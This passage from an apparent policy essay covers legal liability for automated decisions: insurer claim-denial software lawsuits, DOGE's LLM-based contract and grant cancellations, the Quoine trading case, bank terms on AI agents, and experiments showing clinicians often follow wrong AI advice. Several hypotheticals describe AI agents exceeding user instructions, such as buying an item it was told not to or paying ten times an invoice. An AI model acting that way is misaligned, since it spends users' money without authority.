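The plaintiffs suing Humana make nearly the same allegations, but the Kentucky court thought that most of their claims concerned the product Humana had sold, whereas Tunheim thought that the plaintiffs in his case were ultimately complaining about denied benefits. Humana's members say they paid for an individual assessment by medical professionals and got an assessment by AI. The court can decide whether that is true without deciding whether any patient should have received more care.

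On this view, people can bring most of the claims without first completing an appeal. The contract claims also cover everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never filed an insurance claim. The court let the fraud claim proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Humana concealed the algorithm and that they would have paid less, or not bought a plan, had they known. The court says in one sentence of its opinion that federal law blocks the unjust-enrichment claim, but its reasoning and final order let that claim proceed.

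Humana argued that its coverage document was not a contract, but the court accepted the document's description of itself as "part of our contract with you". Humana also argued that CMS already regulates misleading statements by insurers. The court answered that, if the allegations are true, no member would get far enough in the appeals process for the agency to review what Humana had done.

One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, alleges that she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal. Even if Humana's records confirm this, they may not show whether nH Predict or a person caused the repeated denials. Humana contests the suit and filed its *Answer to Amended Complaint* in September 2025.

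### PxDx and the suit against Cigna

Cigna's program, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is much simpler than nH Predict. It compares codes with a list, so it is a fixed-rule system rather than machine learning.

Suppose a doctor tests a patient's vitamin D level because of fatigue and sends Cigna a claim with codes for the test and the diagnosis. Cigna has a list of diagnoses for which it considers the test necessary. If fatigue is on the list, the system can pay the claim. Otherwise, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can sign its denial in a batch with other claims that didn't match. The patient may then have to pay for a test that has already been done.

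In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were approving the list's results without reading the patients' records.

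The speed of the denials does not show how many were wrong. If the list is good and the codes are accurate, a mismatch may be a sound reason to refuse payment. But if the list omitted a valid diagnosis, the system would flag every patient with that diagnosis, and the doctor signing the batch would have no chance to notice the error.

Cigna says that PxDx is not AI, that it helps doctors get paid faster, and that it applies to inexpensive tests and procedures that patients have already had. If so, the program can deny payment for care but can't prevent patients from receiving it. This is an important difference from nH Predict, because a refund can fully correct most wrongful denials of payment for a past test. But a refund helps only patients who ask for one, and few people will spend hours disputing a small bill.

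Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna. ERISA, a federal law, governs the employer insurance that many Cigna customers have, so the case does not involve the Medicare Act. In March 2025 the court let part of the suit proceed. Under the terms of the health plans, a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge thought that if Cigna had relied on PxDx instead, as alleged, that conflicted with those terms. As in the UnitedHealth case, the claim could proceed because of how the insurer had described its own process. A later ruling went partly in Cigna's favour, but the company was still defending the suit in late September 2026.

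In the PxDx litigation, the parties largely agree on the order of events, and the court has to decide whether signing a batch counts as a medical director's decision. In the nH Predict cases, the parties still disagree about whether doctors reached their own conclusions.

### Rules about who may deny a claim

Medicare's rules already address both problems. A Medicare Advantage insurer must base a decision about medical need on the individual patient's circumstances, including their medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 CMS explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but it may not end coverage because of the prediction alone and must first look at the patient's current condition.

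This guidance closely fits the dispute over nH Predict, but the plaintiffs in Minnesota cannot use state law to enforce it. Tunheim dismissed several of their claims because Medicare already has rules on the subject. Enforcement therefore falls mainly to CMS, which would have to examine how a denial was decided, even when a doctor had signed it, to find a violation.

California passed the best-known state law, SB 1120 or the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in 2024. It covers simple software as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its program only follows rules. Other states' laws are worded differently. The start dates of all five laws below have passed.

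| State law | In force from | Main limit on denials for lack of medical need |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a qualified health professional may deny, and software must not rely solely on group data |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the denial, even in part |
| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | Software must use the patient's own information and may not itself deny care |
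| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the only basis for a denial |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually |

An insurer could probably satisfy Nebraska's law by having a doctor briefly consider one fact besides the program's output, while Arizona's would make it hard to defend signing denials in batches. Texas has the strictest wording, but someone would still have to show that the program helped make the decision rather than just informing the person who made it. California also requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically, which could reveal errors that nobody appeals.

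State laws leave out many of the people in these lawsuits. They generally do not apply when an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself and hires an insurer only to process them. They are also unlikely to protect members of Medicare Advantage plans, because the Medicare Act overrides state rules on how those insurers decide claims. Even if Gene Lokken had lived in California and broken his leg after SB 1120 took effect, he would probably have had to rely on CMS to enforce Medicare's rule.

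## Who bears the loss when software makes contracts or payments

The patients suing UnitedHealth can cite its promise that clinicians make the decisions, but suppliers and grant holders whose agreements end because of a software analysis may have no similar promise to enforce.

### The veterans' contracts

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team created by President Trump, looked for contracts to end at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the script that DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia had written for the search, and described it in June 2025. The script used an OpenAI language model to judge from each contract's text whether it was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it.

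The script sent only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages, so the model assessed long contracts without most of their terms. It also wrongly valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These valuation errors had a common cause, and simply sorting the list by value could have exposed them because the same figure would have appeared again and again.

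The script marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. The department defended the work. It had said in March 2025 that its cancellations followed a review by the staff responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials.

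If that review was thorough, the label was only a recommendation. But the published evidence does not show how often staff rejected a label. DOGE was looking for cuts regardless of the script, so the department might have ended some of the two dozen contracts anyway, and the evidence does not show how many.

A supplier who loses a contract this way can recover only part of the loss. US government contracts generally let the government withdraw for its own convenience, with or without a good reason. The government then pays for completed work and the cost of winding down, but not the profit the supplier expected from the unfinished work. The researchers who relied on the sequencing machine were not parties to the contract and have no claim under it.

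### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Court filings later showed that two DOGE employees had picked many of them by giving ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asking whether each related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The prompt asked for answers of under 120 characters and did not define DEI.

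Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to order them. In her view, the use of ChatGPT did not excuse the government.

As with Robodebt, the effect of automation is hard to separate from the effect of an unlawful policy. A perfectly accurate model would still have flagged a large share of history and literature projects, because the question was whether a project had any connection at all. Two employees who read every application and applied the same test would have broken the same law. ChatGPT made it possible to apply the test to many grants without reading the applications. The ruling came 13 months after the terminations, too late for a project that had already dismissed its staff.

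### An exchange that reversed its customers' trades

Private companies have also tried to avoid the consequences of what their software did. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, where the trading firm B2C2 bought and sold through its own program. Both companies' programs followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

In April 2017 Quoine's staff failed to update some passwords, and the program that normally supplied most of the exchange's offers lost its connection to outside prices. The list of offers became nearly empty. B2C2's program could no longer calculate a price from the list, so it used a fallback its programmer had set, 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's software then classed some customers who had borrowed ether as having too little collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available,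 which was now B2C2's.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine's staff discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, although its terms said that completed orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. Under Singapore law, one party's mistake about a fundamental term can undo a contract if the other party knew of the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. In 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal held, by four judges to one, that the knowledge that counted was that of the person who programmed B2C2's software. It asked whether, at any point between writing the program and the trades, he had known or suspected that someone would accept such a price only by mistake. He had chosen the fallback to protect B2C2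 when market data ran out, and the court found that he had not expected to profit from such a mistake. Quoine was therefore in breach and had to pay damages.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Anyone who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have recognised a mistake immediately. His test seems better suited to programs that run unattended, because a firm gains no advantage from having nobody watching. The majority's test gives traders more certainty, since a sale does not become doubtful just because somebody later finds the price surprising.

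The majority's approach works best for software that follows fixed rules, because a programmer can in principle work out the results beforehand. The developer of a language model cannot list the offers the model will make, so asking what the developer had in mind may not help. The court left such systems for a later case.

A hard block on trades far from the last market price would have prevented the loss. Stock exchanges also have rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades, so traders know in advance when a sale may not stand. Quoine had instead promised that trades would stand, so it had to pay for the loss.

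### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, published on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

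The airline argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

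Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the case does not show whether the chatbot used machine learning. The ruling also does not bind other courts. But its reasoning is hard to reject, because someone has to be responsible and software cannot be. US law does not let a program own property or owe damages, according to a legal analysis described in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). A court therefore has to assign the program's payments to a user, a developer, a platform or some other legal person.

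### The default rule and the missing stop

The person who uses the program usually bears the loss. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about it at the time. The definition includes both simple ordering scripts and AI agents.

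The model law makes an exception for some human errors. Suppose a woman orders printer cartridges from a website and types 100 instead of 10. She can cancel the order if the seller's program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the seller promptly and return the cartridges unused, following the seller's instructions. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms.

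A page that shows the total and asks the customer to confirm it is enough to defeat the exception. The seller therefore has a legal reason to add this step, which takes each customer a few seconds. The law requires only that the step give the customer an opportunity to catch a mistake, regardless of how well it works. The Citigroup trader who clicked through a $196 billion total also had such an opportunity.

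The exception fits AI agents badly. It protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's program. If the woman correctly asks her own AI agent for 10 cartridges and it orders 100, she has not made an error, and her agent has dealt with the seller. The default rule would probably treat the order as hers. If she mistypes the number and the agent orders without asking her to confirm, she has made an error, but a court would have to decide whether the agent is hers or its provider's. Even then, the provider failed to give her a chance to correct the error, while the contract she wants to cancel is with the seller.

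The ordinary law of mistake still applies. A seller who sees an order for 10,000 cartridges from a private address may have reason to suspect an error, but may have no reason to if the order is for 100.

### Which payments can come back

If the order stands or the seller refuses to cooperate, the customer's position depends heavily on how the agent paid. The table shows the usual position in the United States.

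| Method | After the payment has gone |
|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer can reverse the charge after a dispute, for example if goods never arrived |
| Debit card | The bank must investigate reported errors, and card-network rules allow some other disputes |
| Ordinary electronic bank transfer | The sender's bank can reverse some errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount, within days |
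| Wire transfer | Recall requires the receiving bank's agreement |
| Instant payment | Final; the sender can only ask for the money back |
| Cryptocurrency | Nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer, though the recipient can send the money back |

Even within one bank, a customer's ability to cancel a payment can depend on the type of transfer. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, as it stood in April 2026, customers have 30 minutes to cancel a personal transfer abroad, a right that federal law provides. They can cancel a domestic wire only before Citibank has sent it. After that, Citibank and the receiving bank must both consent, and either bank may deduct charges from any money returned.

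For some transfers between accounts at Citibank, the bank must decide within ten business days whether there was an error, or provisionally refund the customer and take up to 45 days to decide. If a domestic wire has the wrong account number, the customer bears any loss. Under Citibank's agreement, the security check confirms that a request is authorised and is "not intended to detect errors" in it, so a software agent that logs in correctly would pass even if it sent $4,000 instead of $400.

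A credit card is therefore much safer for an agent to use than a wire transfer or cryptocurrency, at least for errors that the card rules cover. An operator can choose the payment method before the agent spends anything, and can also cap the amount, which limits the loss with any method.

### Unauthorised payments and disobedient agents

Suppose a man gives an AI agent his bank login and asks it to pay a plumber $400. If a thief steals the login from the man's own computer and takes $4,000, the payment is unauthorised. Under Regulation E, the US rules on electronic payments from consumer accounts, the man loses at most $50 if he reports the theft within two business days of learning of it. The limit rises to $500 if he takes longer, and he can lose more if he ignores his bank statement for over 60 days.

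If the agent instead misreads a $400 invoice and pays the plumber $4,000, the customer is in a weaker position. Regulation E does not treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the payer access to the account and has not told the bank to withdraw it. The official commentary applies this even when the payer exceeds the customer's instructions. The rule was written for payers such as relatives and colleagues, and it made sense to leave the loss with the customer who chose to trust them. If it applies to the agent, the customer has to recover the extra $3,600 from the plumber or the agent's provider.

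It is uncertain whether the rule applies. Regulation E refers to giving access to a person, and an agent is not a person, although its provider is. In *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026), a lawyer warns that purchases made by AI could dramatically increase banks' liability under these rules. The lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer law and lead to litigation.

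PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase. A credit card charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it lacked even apparent authority, meaning that the customer gave nobody a reason to think that person had permission. A customer who has stored a card with an agent may find that hard to argue.

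Sometimes a purchase goes wrong even though nobody in the payment chain has failed. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with $5,000 to plan a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The agent stayed within its budget, and the airline and hotel supplied exactly what it ordered. Card disputes mainly deal with stolen cards and sellers who don't deliver, so they offer little help. Wagman says no rule currently determines whether the user, the agent's provider, the seller or the payment company should bear the loss.

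It can also be hard to prove what went wrong. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The provider has a record of the instruction, the retailer has an order from the user's account, and the payment service has a charge. These records may all be accurate without showing that the charge went against the user's instruction.

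This can happen because the user may have given the agent general permission weeks earlier to shop. The retailer's system checks that this permission is valid, but the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider. To block the purchase outright, the provider would have to turn each request into limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", that the retailer and payment service can check before every action. The user would approve the limits first, in case the provider had misinterpreted the request.

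Google's Agent Payments Protocol already produces signed records of what a user asked for and approved. These records help show what the user authorised, but as Wagman points out, a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the request. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep records of their actions. It would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the final charge across all the companies involved.

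### What the banks' terms say

In October 2026, several large US banks moved to restrict what outside AI agents can do with customers' accounts. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that these agents can view accounts but cannot move money on their own. Bank of America said its restriction would last until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and that a person should approve money leaving an account (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026).

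Safety is probably not a bank's only motive for blocking an agent. Albu says banks told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Customers would gain, but banks would lose cheap funding, so a bank has a reason to block even an agent that works perfectly.

Some customers will give an agent their login anyway, and in November banks revised their terms to address this. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reported Citi's change on 20 November. The next day, a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, added that PNC and Citizens had made similar changes and that Wells Fargo's would take effect on 24 November. Wells Fargo was by then telling customers that they were responsible for what their agents did with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers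 They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

Under a new section of Citi's user agreement, if a customer lets an outside agent into an account, the bank will "consider any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". This applies even if the action contradicts the customer's prompt, and the bank accepts no duty to investigate. The definition of an agent includes software that is not autonomous, so it would cover a simple script that logs in to download statements. The definition excludes agents that the bank provides.

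The section covers two kinds of loss, and the difference in wording may matter in court. When an agent misreads or exceeds its instructions, the customer is responsible "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". When the login leaks from the agent, the bank again treats whatever follows as authorised, but that sentence contains no exception.

The first part largely repeats Regulation E's commentary on people who exceed their authority. The second part looks harder to enforce. A customer who gave his login to an agent did not give it to the thief who later stole it from the agent's provider, and US law does not let a bank's contract take away a consumer's rights under these rules by calling the theft authorised. But a customer who reads the terms may believe a claim is hopeless and never make one.

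Business customers have less protection because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. A shop owner whose agent sends a wrong wire would depend mostly on commercial law and the bank's terms.

Citizens Bank's rule on shared logins has much the same effect as a clause about AI. Under its *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions*, as they stood in March 2026, a customer who shares a login is responsible for a third party's payments "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization", subject to separate provisions on unauthorised use. The change described in the November reports may therefore be smaller than they suggest, at least for Citizens customers.

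In April 2025, PNC Bank's *Online Banking Security Pledge & Bill Pay Guarantee* promised to refund unauthorised transactions from consumer accounts, provided the customer had followed the bank's guidelines. Such a guarantee does little to protect a customer if the bank treats everything a software agent does as authorised.

California is examining whether bank terms unfairly shift losses from AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The examination does not establish that any bank has broken the law.

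### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

The banks have a reasonable argument against having to refund every disappointing purchase an agent makes. A bank can see that an agent spent $4,000 but not that the customer asked it to spend $400, and the bank did not choose the agent. If banks had to give these refunds, customers could use unreliable agents at the banks' expense, and some would falsely deny having asked for a purchase.

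But the customer cannot easily prevent the error either. The agent's provider knows the instruction, controls the software and decides whether it must ask before paying. Wagman suggests assigning the loss to whichever party could have prevented it at the lowest cost, which will often be the provider when the software misreads an instruction. A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS also thinks that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The case for making the provider bear the loss is weaker when the customer's instruction was ambiguous.

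When card companies introduced cards with chips, they made whichever party had not adopted the technology pay for certain losses from counterfeit cards. That gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for software agents could make the provider pay if its agent bought something without a required approval.

OpenAI's agents currently ask for approval before every purchase with ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service the company launched in November 2026. Wagman, who founded an AI company, thinks this requirement will not and should not last, because an agent that always asks for approval only makes checkout faster.

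Whether she is right depends on the size of the purchase. Suppose an agent gets one purchase in 200 wrong, the customer cannot recover the money, and approving a purchase takes the customer 20 seconds, worth about 17 cents at $30 an hour. If the customer notices half the errors, approval saves an average of 15 cents on a $60 purchase, slightly less than it costs, and $5 on a $2,000 flight. Asking for approval only on large or non-refundable purchases would keep most of the benefit. Wagman proposes a limit of this kind, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

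The companies now designing payments by AI agents may not settle among themselves who bears the losses, since each would prefer that another company pay. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* describes a symposium in autumn 2025 where US banks discussed consumer protection for these payments. A year later, several of those banks were making customers bear the losses.

### The European Union's rules

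The European Union has made it easier to claim against the makers of software, but only for certain kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker cannot exclude this liability in its contract terms.

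This could help a patient whose surgeon relied on faulty navigation software, but it would do little for most people discussed in this section. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner did not use professionally. It excludes purely financial losses, such as a mistaken payment or a cancelled contract. Only individuals can claim, so a supplier company could not.

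Under the directive, a family may have a claim against the maker of an AI agent that deletes its photographs, but a company has no such claim if the agent deletes its accounts. If the family can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, it may have no loss to claim for.

Claims under the directive are mainly against makers, but the operator usually decides whether to keep a stop in place. The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who claim that someone was at fault in using AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's ordinary law.

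EU data-protection law is more useful against operators. It generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The ban applies to fixed rules as well as machine learning, and since the SCHUFA ruling it can cover a score that a lender follows closely.

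People can claim compensation for breaches, including for financial loss, but they have to prove the loss and that the breach caused it. Proving the cause may be difficult if a human reviewer would have reached the same decision. The protection covers only individuals and their personal data, so it would not have helped B2C2 recover its bitcoin.

### Whether insurers still cover the loss

An operator that has to pay for a loss may not be covered by its insurance. Some business insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI, though the market as a whole has not. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. An insurer can add one, leave it out or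 negotiate.

The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its own. The filings therefore show that insurers want the option to exclude AI claims, but not how many customers have lost cover.

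Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering some losses from underperforming chatbots and other AI tools, through the company Armilla. Doctronic also found malpractice cover for its prescription renewals in Utah. An insurer pricing such a policy has a reason to ask which stops the operator uses, and could charge more if there are none.

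The wording of an exclusion matters because many systems that cause harm are not AI. An exclusion for generative AI would probably not affect a claim over Quoine's fixed-rule trading software, but it could remove cover for an agent that ordered goods on a language model's instructions. A business that replaces a simple payment program with an AI agent could therefore lose its insurance for an error its policy used to cover.

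## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Many remedies for automation errors put a person back in the process. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial, and Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. In the cost formula, such a reviewer is worth little unless d, the share of errors they catch, is reasonably high. Researchers can measure how people respond to errors by giving them advice known to be wrong. Most of these experiments involve doctors.

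### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023 the medical journal *JAMA* published an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American hospital clinicians read about patients with sudden breathing failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause, without help for two patients and with a machine-learning model's estimates for six. The researchers had deliberately biased the estimates for three of those six. They also randomised whether clinicians saw an image-based explanation of the model's output.

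Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that level, in percentage points.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal estimates | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased estimates | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from biased estimates was about four times the benefit from normal ones. Clinicians without explanations would have done better with no model if more than about one patient in five had come with biased estimates. The explanations recovered only about two points of the loss, and that improvement could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites the experiment as evidence that visual explanations do not fix overreliance.

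A smaller experiment from the same year found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

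### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

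The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. They named the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the difference on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have with no advice. It also cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

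The format of the advice can matter as much as the doctor's training. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked without advice. The other three each saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one format, either a single answer, a ranked list of five possibilities, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. The errors were GPT-4's own, so they are more realistic than inserted ones, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

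| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis | Change in accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 25% to 31% | +5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Ranked list | 65% (top choice) | 63% to 80% | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Radiologists rejected about 70% or more of the wrong diagnoses when they saw a bare answer, but as few as 20% when they saw a list of possible diagnoses. A list resembles how doctors normally reason, so its top choice may look as if someone has already considered the alternatives. These figures are upper limits on the share of errors the radiologists corrected, because they could reject a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one.

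The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than the table suggests, because that format also produced more correct diagnoses. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

### How often a reviewer misses an error

An AI tool can improve doctors' average accuracy and still lead them to abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing a language-model assistant's answer and citations. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study had no randomised comparison group, so some of the gain could have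 come from considering each question twice.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48 decisions (35%), or 2.3% of all decisions. A hospital estimating harm to patients needs the 2.3% figure, but an operator deciding whether its reviewers would catch a fault needs the 35% figure, because a single underlying error can make the advice wrong in every case.

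*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of an AI system for lung samples, in which pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. This is good evidence that the tool was safe under the trial's conditions. It does not show that the pathologists were good at catching errors, since the rate would also be low if the AI had rarely been wrong.

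Citations appeared to make the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study more willing to accept good advice and less able to resist bad advice. The physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when at least one citation seemed to support a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when none did. The researchers did not randomise the citations, so a wrong answer's plausibility may have both persuaded the physicians and made its citations look better.

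Doctors can also fail to benefit from correct advice. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 did well alone but did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of physicians who could use it. In a later trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A reviewer may therefore correct some of the machine's errors but introduce new ones by overruling correct output.

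### Bank staff, officials and claims reviewers

The closest experiment with bank staff tested whether they would prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in banking and half in human resources. Each participant saw 12 pairs of real applicants and chose one from each pair for a small loan or a simulated job. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI, with a "fair" machine-learning model that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men.

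The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, although the researchers had told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The professionals had some reason to follow the generic model, however. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic model predicted performance somewhat more accurately (about 92% compared with 85%). A loan officer whose employer rewards repayment has a similar incentive. In interviews, participants also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment is therefore better evidence about incentives than about whether bank staff notice mistakes.

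Evidence from benefit offices is thinner. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial with caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide claims. The trial found that a language-model chatbot helped them answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate. *Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?* (Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in a Danish unemployment insurance fund, but it tested whether a new algorithmic tool made staff more cynical and tired of change, not whether they caught its errors.

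An experiment with 1,345 civil servants found no sign that they deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. It took place shortly after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made the participants more wary. The result also does not show that officials catch an algorithm's errors, because they could accept bad advice equally often from both.

No published randomised trial appears to have given a known set of machine errors to insurance claims reviewers, benefit officers who decide claims, or staff who approve payments, and counted how many they caught. Insurers and banks could run one cheaply on old cases. Until they do, estimates of d for these jobs have to come mostly from studies of doctors, who have longer training and usually know more about each case.

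### Why attentive people miss errors

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and explained automation bias as a problem of attention. People with several things to do give less attention to a task that a machine seems to have done already. On this account, even a conscientious reviewer can miss errors, because checking a reliable machine usually looks like the least useful part of the job.

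Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the Pakistani trial, half of the flawed set was wrong. If a payment program makes an error in one case in 200, a clerk who checks 100 cases a day will get one about every two days. Experiments with many errors may therefore overstate how alert reviewers would be at work.

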